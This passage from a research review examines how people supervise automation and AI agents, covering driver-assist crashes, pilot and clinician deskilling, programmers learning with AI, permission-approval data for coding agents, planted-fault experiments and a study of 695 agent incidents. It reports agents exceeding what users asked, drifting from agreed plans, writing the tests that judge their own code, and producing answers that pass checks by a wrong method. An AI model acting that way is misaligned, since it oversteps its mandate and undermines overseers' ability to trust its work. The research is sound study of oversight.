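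NHTSA has since begun investigating newer systems. Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the agency stepped up an investigation covering 3.2 million Teslas after crashes in which the Full Self-Driving software failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. Another investigation concerns 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the software. The journalist David Shepardson reported that NHTSA also had three investigations of BlueCruise pending when the NTSB published its findings. An open investigation is a reason for concern, but not yet a finding about drivers or their cars.

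Drivers' accounts of whether the automation was in control can be wrong. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reported that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He may have been mistaken about whether he or the software was controlling the speed, or he may have pressed the wrong pedal, and the car's data can't show which.

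Crash counts also depend on how manufacturers learn about crashes, so a manufacturer that is good at detecting them will look worse than one that is not. US manufacturers have to report serious crashes if a level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. By the end of 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total, and Ford had submitted 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data transmitted by its cars. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

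Even complete reports would not show how often supervision succeeds. In *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, Dnistran reported in December 2026 that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles in five years. Nobody knows how often they noticed a problem and took over during those miles. If drivers missed ten failures and crashed each time, they might have caught 90 others or 9,990. Their success rate would be 90 per cent in the first case and 99.9 per cent in the second, but investigators would have the same ten crashes to study.

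For the same reason, we cannot use these cases to determine whether risk rises with autonomy. We would need to compare systems with different amounts of autonomy, including data on the failures that people caught and the distance each system travelled. Investigators may also be more likely to blame overreliance when a car has automation. If the San Antonio driver had been steering by hand while looking at the screen, investigators would probably have blamed distraction.

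### Complacency as a hindsight label

Some researchers think investigators should be much more careful with words such as "complacency". In a 2004 article, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that these words often rename a failure without explaining it. An investigator may say that a crew did not monitor the speed because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that they did not monitor it. Hindsight makes this worse, because an investigator who knows how the flight ended also knows which instrument mattered, while the crew had dozens to look at.

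Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues replied in 2008 that situation awareness and trust are measurable concepts supported by many experiments. That answers the charge that the concepts are empty, but the objection has more force against accident reports than against laboratory research, because experimenters can compare people under different conditions, while an investigator usually has one crew and one outcome.

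In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent. She argued that the human operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her examples was Air France 447.

The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash fits her argument fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. However, the operator chose to watch a phone and had more power to prevent the crash than the Air France pilots, who faced a sudden failure without suitable training.

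Asiana argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain speed after a pilot put it in HOLD. The NTSB put the crew's mistakes first in its findings, but it also cited the complexity of the automation and how poorly Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described it. Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, said designers trying to compensate for human unreliability had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types", WGBH reported.

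Ford responded to the BlueCruise findings by noting that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures", according to KTVZ. But a car can hit a stopped vehicle even when its level 2 system works as designed, because the design relies on the driver to handle such hazards. If investigators looked only for broken parts, they would blame the driver for almost every such crash.

Investigators can avoid some of the hindsight problem by judging behaviour against a standard that does not depend on the outcome. For the San Antonio driver, they could use one from Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, which requires cars with its top rating to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30. He looked away for at least 14 seconds, so he was inattentive by that measure, and it would have been fair to call him complacent even if the lane had been clear. Ford's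 design also compares poorly with the standard, because a driver has to look at the road for two seconds to reset Euro NCAP's timer, ten times as long as BlueCruise required.

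## Loss of manual and diagnostic skill over months and years

When a pilot or driver fails to step in, an investigator often can't tell whether that person had briefly lost track of the situation or no longer had the ability to handle it. NASA slides on airline accidents treat these as separate causes, giving Asiana 214 as an example of lost awareness and listing "atrophied skills" under another heading. A pilot who has lost awareness may recover by studying the instruments, if there is time, but this may not help a pilot who has forgotten how to work out what conflicting readings mean.

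To test for lost skill, researchers have to take the automation away from someone who is already alert and knows what is going on. They also need to know how well that person could do the job before, because a skill someone never had can look just like one that has faded.

### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Another airline pilot sat beside each of them and carried out their requests, but gave no advice.

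The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised with all the flying aids off. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when flying by hand and 1 of 48 on autopilot, and the type of automation had no significant effect. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

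The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But only one pilot finished without an error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

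The researchers also switched off the instrument-fault warnings and introduced three faults. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but often did not identify the fault in time. Twelve pilots followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although another altimeter in the cockpit was working. When the researchers blocked the airspeed system, a fault much like the one on Air France 447, 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

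It is harder to show that these pilots had lost skills. Nobody had tested them before they moved to automated aircraft, and there was no comparison group from older aircraft. All 16 recalled considerable early training in beacon navigation, so they had probably been able to do it. Casner's team cited a 1971 experiment that does have a baseline. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Control skills held up well, but memory for procedures and the ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated. However, those pilots did not fly at all during the four months, whereas airline pilots watch the automation navigate every working day.

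Watching the flight may help pilots keep their skills only if they pay attention. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors (r = .56) and set off more stall warnings (r = .76). The researchers suggested that pilots who habitually let their minds wander lose more skill. However, they measured mind wandering in the same sessions as the errors, so these pilots may just have been paying less attention that day.

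Some of the weakness in diagnosis may come from gaps in training rather than lost skill. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than the others. Casner's team thought that airlines might practise only a few familiar failures. If so, some pilots may never have learned to diagnose an unfamiliar one.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

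The best-known evidence that AI erodes a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but they used it only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

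In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In roughly the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 unassisted examinations. This fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. The records did not give the reason for the examination for 37 per cent of patients, or how long the doctor spent looking.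 The decline was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, and Budzyń's team acknowledged that some of it could be regression to the mean. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

In the same study, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. In randomised trials, this kind of AI appears to raise detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggested instead that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors in them did worse than usual when the AI was off. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

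Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had nearly 28 years' experience on average and did almost half of their later examinations unaided, so three months was very little time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the AI. This is closer to complacency and might be quick to reverse.

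A newer trial fits that explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
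|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in the Polish study was 0.69, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. Pedersen and colleagues noted that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggested that the effect might disappear once doctors stop using AI.

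The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the others may have improved through ordinary practice, since the trial lasted well over a year for them. Improvement through practice is also a problem for a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that unassisted detection held steady after AI arrived. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), Okumura's team reported no evidence of deskilling but still advised caution. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

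### Skills that people never acquire

These pilots and most of these endoscopists had learned their jobs without the automation. Someone who starts with it may never gain the skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as a decline in competence that a clinician already had, which excludes newcomers who never gained it. A before-and-after study would also miss the problem, because these newcomers would do badly both times.

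Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, looked for this effect in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of the programmers had used. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin reported as a 17 per cent difference (*p* = .01). Its members were not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a person most needs to supervise AI-written code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors, a median of three against one, and had to resolve these themselves. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although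 Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, described them as mostly junior. So experienced people can also fail to learn something new when AI does it for them.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
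| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand the library learned far more than those who only wanted working code. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that participants chose their own approach. The more curious participants may have learned more whichever approach they used. The 86 per cent average also comes from only two people.

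Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested what 55 computing students remembered immediately after three programming tasks and again 48 hours later. Students with ChatGPT wrote better code than those with only web search (89 per cent against 69), but recalled less about it. They scored 41 per cent on the first test and 39 per cent on the second, while the web search group scored 53 and then 52. Both groups forgot very little, with no significant difference in how much they forgot, so the ChatGPT users scored lower after two days because they had learned less to begin with.

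Longer studies are scarce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with a chatbot or by traditional means. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. It also describes trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, in which people did worse without AI after using it, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints. However, in a trial by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays without any detectable effect on what the writers learned. Forty-five days is also much shorter than a career, and none of these trials shows whether people catch up once a job requires the skill.

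### Whether more autonomy speeds the loss

Nearly all of this research compares some automation with none, or the same people before and after they got it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing more autonomy against less. In that experiment, 54 computing students built a small web game using either an agent that edited their files directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, which students had to adapt or replace with their own code.

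The agent users' games met more of the requirements than the chatbot users' games, but the agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Even those who approved the agent's changes one file at a time scored below the chatbot users' average. When both groups later added features with only the chatbot, they did about equally well. The agent users had better code to start from, which seems to have made up for understanding it less.

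This is fairly good evidence that people understand less when the machine writes more of the code. The study took about two hours, so it doesn't show that they lost a skill or would learn more slowly over a year. Students also had to answer without looking at their code, apart from the snippets in the questions, whereas a programmer at work can open the file. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people would not have to think about what to ask, but they did not test this.

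Over longer periods, autonomy probably affects skill through how much practice it leaves the operator. The pilots Casner studied flew an average of 623 hours a year. If automation needed a pilot to take over once every 100 hours, a pilot flying that much would get about six chances a year to practise. If it needed this only once every 1,000 hours, the pilot would wait about 19 months between chances. But once a machine does all the navigating, the pilot gets no navigation practice, and automating other tasks can't reduce it further. More autonomy might then cause more skills to fade without making any one of them fade faster.

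Nobody appears to have run the experiment needed to find out how the degree of automation affects the loss of manual and diagnostic skill. Researchers would have to assign professionals to different degrees of automation for a year or more, and test them without it before, during and after.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who spends less effort on spotting growths might spend more on making sure the camera sees the whole lining of the bowel. They argued that this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own study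 as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

An expert quoted by Britain's Science Media Centre put the argument more bluntly as "who cares if more cancer is identified", then countered that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. The Polish figures are weak support for the first position, because doctors using the AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. The argument would be much stronger in a setting where AI clearly raises detection.

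How much this skill loss matters also depends on whether the work can stop when the machine fails, as Bainbridge argued. A doctor can usually postpone an examination until someone has fixed the AI, but a crew over the Atlantic has to keep flying the plane without the automation.

People who only review a machine's work need some, but not all, of the skills required to do it themselves. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because a programmer can correct a syntax error with a quick search, and they expected remembering syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. Programmers lose little by forgetting syntax, but they cannot review code if they can no longer find the error in a program that runs and gives the wrong answer.

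## People supervising AI agents: usage records, interviews and experiments

A developer who uses an AI agent writes less code and supervises more. Suppose a developer wants an agent to add a password-reset page to a website. The developer sets the goal and may forbid some actions, such as deleting files. The agent proposes a plan, which the developer can read and correct. As it works, the agent asks permission to edit files or run commands. The developer can follow the log of its actions, interrupt it, or do something else. At the end, the developer checks the result by reading the code, running tests or just trying out the page.

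Each step is a chance to catch a different kind of mistake. Reading the plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the request, but not that it will later depart from the plan. Approving commands one at a time can stop a deletion, but a series of harmless-looking commands may still produce a faulty page. So a developer who gives up one kind of check may be neglecting to supervise the agent, or may be relying on a better check at another step.

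### How long agents work alone

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

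The 27 hours is how long the task would take a person, not how long an agent works unattended. An agent might finish such a task in two hours, with its user stepping in every ten minutes. Some increases in time horizon are also less impressive than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Time horizons are therefore a guide to how much work people could hand over at once, but not to the involvement interval.

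Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more direct measure for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It records how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat.

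At that time, most turns ended within a minute, giving the user a chance to step in, and a very small share ran much longer. Turn length is an imperfect measure of the user's involvement, because a faster model shortens turns without increasing that involvement, and the user may be away when a turn ends. Agents have improved a great deal since January 2026, so the typical turn may now be longer.

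### Approving more and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can let it act without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 did it in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

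Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission requests, and that the many requests lead over time to approval fatigue, which Mitchell and colleagues worried about. On this reading, the figures show complacency, as people get used to clicking "approve" and then stop doing even that. The extra interruptions are not very reassuring, because many had little to do with catching errors. Users interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information in 32 per cent of cases, but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others users wanted to take the next step themselves.

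Anthropic preferred another explanation, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible because people often can't tell from a single command whether the whole job is going well. Anthropic also later reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, which is a long time to keep approving commands. Some of the change may also come from people adjusting a default setting they never liked. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have stepped in less because the agent was making fewer mistakes.

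Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures how well users catch damaging actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which would do damage, and its user refuses 70. The approval rate is 93 per cent whether those 70 include all 20 damaging requests or none of them.

Interruptions per turn can also rise just because turns get longer. A user who interrupts 5 per cent of two-minute turns interrupts once every 40 minutes of the agent's work, while one who interrupts 9 per cent of five-minute turns interrupts once every 56 minutes.

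The experienced users may also have preferred automatic approval from the start, because they were such heavy users. The study's comparison covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by then. Following the same people over time would give better evidence that experience changes behaviour.

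To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a record of the agent's mistakes that does not depend on whether the user noticed them. They could then see what share each user stopped before they caused damage, and how this changed with experience. Users who are becoming complacent should catch a smaller share of serious mistakes than the stakes warrant, while users who are supervising more sensibly should keep catching them and spend less time on trivial requests.

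Automatic approval is quite reasonable when little is at stake, as in a throwaway project with a backup. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in some way in 67 per cent of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest. But a Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not check the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. Some customers may also have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic could not see it.

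An agent that asks for help at the right times could make up for some of the lost checking, though even a well-designed agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't detected. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. However, *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real sessions with coding agents, found that agents rarely signalled uncertainty.

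*SWE-chat* also gives a rare comparison of outcomes. Software changes made by "vibe coding", in which people leave the writing to the agent, introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone, and about 3.2 times the rate of changes that people and agents wrote together. The rate for joint work was therefore only about 20 per cent higher than for people alone. The higher rate for vibe coding is a reason to worry about total harm, but developers may choose vibe coding for quick prototypes where security hardly matters. The comparison also doesn't separate agents making more mistakes from people missing more of them.

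### Developers who check the plan

Usage records don't explain why people click what they do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers supervised mostly before the agent started, by splitting large jobs into small ones and drafting plans with it, and after it finished, by reviewing the code. They rarely watched it run. The researchers suspected that the small tasks made watching seem unnecessary, so people who hand over longer tasks may supervise differently.

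Several of the developers judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One looked at the plan and the final result, and did not care what happened in between. This saves a lot of time because a plan is much shorter than the code, and it helps when the agent has misunderstood the goal, which is a common problem. But a good plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out. Developers in the same study described agents that went off on tangents or forgot an important technical decision hours after making it.

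The developers took other shortcuts too. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although the agent had sometimes written the tests. One gave the same request to two agents and was more confident if they agreed, which helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". More checking would not have helped much, because this developer did not know Go well enough to judge the code.

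Some of these shortcuts were sensible supervision rather than complacency, since important code deserves closer checking. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, and another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, because developers can report only the errors they eventually found.

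Participants in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) could see a full record of what a coding agent had done, but they usually went straight to the part that would answer a particular question rather than reviewing all of it. This is efficient when someone already suspects a problem, but it is less likely to reveal one that nobody suspects.

A developer who believes that an agent is still following a plan it has abandoned is much like a pilot who is mistaken about which autopilot mode is on. Forgetting what an agent is allowed to do is an even closer parallel. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, not for each kind of work. Someone who lets an agent run any command while it tidies a test folder might forget that the permission still applies when it moves on to the customer database, which would be mode confusion in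 the ordinary sense.

In a survey for *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026), 21 software engineers reported frustration with deciding how much autonomy to give coding agents. Their preferences also changed over time, so a setting that suited them one week might not suit them later. Finding out how often users are mistaken about the current setting would require a study that compares their beliefs with the actual settings while they work.

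### The right number from the wrong method

A supervisor can read an agent's plan and check its answer but still miss a mistake made in between. Passi and Singh (2026) described such a case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing how well agents did routine research tasks.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It used a single fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated the averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin of error and the agent would have passed. The team discovered the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had got its answer.

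For example, if three flies speed up by 2, 5 and 8 millimetres a second when the light comes on, the average is 5, and an agent that takes the median instead will also report 5. If the next three speed up by 2, 5 and 14, the average is 7, but the agent will still report 5. A supervisor who checked only the first answer would have good reason to trust the second, even though it is wrong.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, could check this kind of analysis in seconds, without reading the agent's log, by looking at a graph of the left and right legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the graph doesn't show them alternating, something has gone wrong.

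But the graph can look fine even if every label is off by one frame of the video. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another language common in science, numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering will attach each label to the wrong frame. The program runs without an error message, so to catch the mistake a supervisor has to know that it is possible and look for it.

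Passi and Singh argued that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are less noticeable. The older complacency experiments give this some support, but the fieldwork doesn't test it, because it didn't compare supervisors of more and less reliable agents. The team was also looking for mistakes as part of its research, and a scientist who just wants a result before a deadline would probably look less hard. Samir Passi co-wrote this study, the developer interviews and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the agreement among the three is less independent than it might seem.

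### Experiments with deliberately faulty agents

Researchers can measure missed errors reliably if they plant the errors themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent fault, so the code passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

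Participants fixed fewer than half of the silent faults.

| Silent-fault tasks | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| All | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Last three tasks, after participants saw their earlier results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Beginners in Python (6 people) | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57% |
| Straight after a task with a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
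| After a visible failure and then a correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

People who missed a silent fault seldom suspected it, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where this happened. Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents did not. This is a reason to doubt that using agents more automatically makes people better supervisors, although the study compared different people instead of following the same ones over time.

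The last two rows of the table suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that one success can be enough to undo this. However, the 9 per cent figure comes from only six people, and the statistical evidence for the difference is modest (*p* = .046). The tasks also varied in difficulty, with people fixing 8 per cent of silent faults in the hardest and 75 per cent in the easiest. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

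Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the fault, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the fault (62 per cent against 43 per cent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Treating frequent clicks and messages in usage records as a sign of good supervision could therefore be misleading.

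This experiment shows that people can be confident and wrong about an agent's work, but not that greater autonomy made them worse at finding errors. Nobody wrote the code by hand or used a less autonomous agent for comparison, so the participants might have missed similar faults in a colleague's work. The agent was also wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. In ordinary use, people may encounter serious faults much less often, and the older research on rare failures suggests they would be less likely to catch them.

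The experiment by Balepur and colleagues varied how much of the work the AI did by comparing a coding agent with a more limited chatbot. Among the agent users, the six who let changes through by simply typing their next request averaged 62 per cent on questions about their own code, while the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78 per cent. The more careful reviewers had also scored higher on a web programming quiz beforehand, so careful review may not explain the whole difference.

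Chatbot users with a stronger background produced better code, but among agent users, novices' code was about as accurate as experts'. The novices understood less of their code, so an employer who looked only at the finished code would struggle to tell which agent users could safely supervise the agent.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured whether people caught errors but kept the agent's autonomy the same, while Balepur and colleagues varied autonomy but measured understanding. Experiments that vary an agent's autonomy and measure how well people catch its errors seem to be scarce. A good one would give everyone the same tasks with the same planted faults. One group would approve each action, another would approve only the plan, a third would see only the result, and a fourth would do the work by hand. The experiment would need to last long enough for participants to get used to an agent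 that is nearly always right.

### Several agents at once

While one agent works, its user can start another. How many agents one person can supervise depends on how long each works alone and how long it takes to check. If each agent works for *W* minutes and then needs *C* minutes of attention, one person can keep

*(W + C) ÷ C*

agents busy. With nine minutes of work and three of checking, that makes four agents. Someone who runs eight at the same pace has only a minute and a half for each check.

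Letting agents work longer between checks doesn't necessarily allow one person to supervise more of them. If agents work for 27 minutes and their results still take three minutes to check, one person can supervise ten. But if checking three times as much work takes three times as long, the number is still four. The formula leaves out the time it takes to remember what each agent was doing, so the real limit is probably lower.

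Much of the difficulty may come from how the agents' work fits together. Two agents can each do their part correctly and still produce something that fails, for example if one gives the other incomplete information. Passi and Singh described a test of Magentic-One, a system of five specialised agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour just to read them, and could look up the answer in less time.

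Better interfaces make supervising several agents more appealing. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for coordinating coding agents that work in parallel. The average rating on a question about supervising agents in future was 4.00 with the interface and 2.56 without it. But people can feel comfortable while missing errors, as the confident participants in Dissanayake's experiment did. A better test would be to plant faults in the work of one, two, four and eight agents and count how many a single supervisor finds.

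## Reported incidents with AI agents

Planted faults can show how often people miss an agent's mistakes in a short session, but not what happens when an agent has access to real files, accounts and customers. Most of the evidence on that comes from reported incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 of them in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* to see how failures between people and agents change as agents do more on their own.

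### Sorting 695 incidents

The incidents came from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, two public collections that summarise reported cases of harm or controversy. Together they held 3,754 records in June 2026. The researchers looked for records that involved one of 98 agent products, were tagged "agentic", or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. They then read the source reports for 950 candidates and dropped 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between an agent and a person. They defined agents broadly, so the final set includes companion chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot.

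The researchers screened 280 of the 2,775 records that this search had left out and found 23 that qualified. If that sample is typical, the search missed about 230 incidents, or about a quarter of all qualifying incidents. All 23 fit the existing categories, so the omissions cast more doubt on the counts than on the categories.

Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into two bands of autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user directed or took part in the work and was involved in each contribution the system made. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent made decisions and acted on them, while the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or observed the results. The bands therefore mainly reflect the involvement interval. They are coarse, because the high band includes both people who approve a plan in advance and people who see only a summary afterwards.

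Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.95 for the autonomy band. With 65 per cent of incidents in one band and 35 per cent in the other, this means they agreed on about 98 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent expected by chance. For the types of failure, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. The coders therefore read the press reports in much the same way, but the reports themselves may be wrong about how closely the user was involved.

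The researchers ended up with 12 types of failure, and an incident can count under several of them.

| Type of failure | What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | People did not know they were dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it was acting | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Users could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 184 | 40 |
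| Limited visibility | Users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent did more than the user had asked | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
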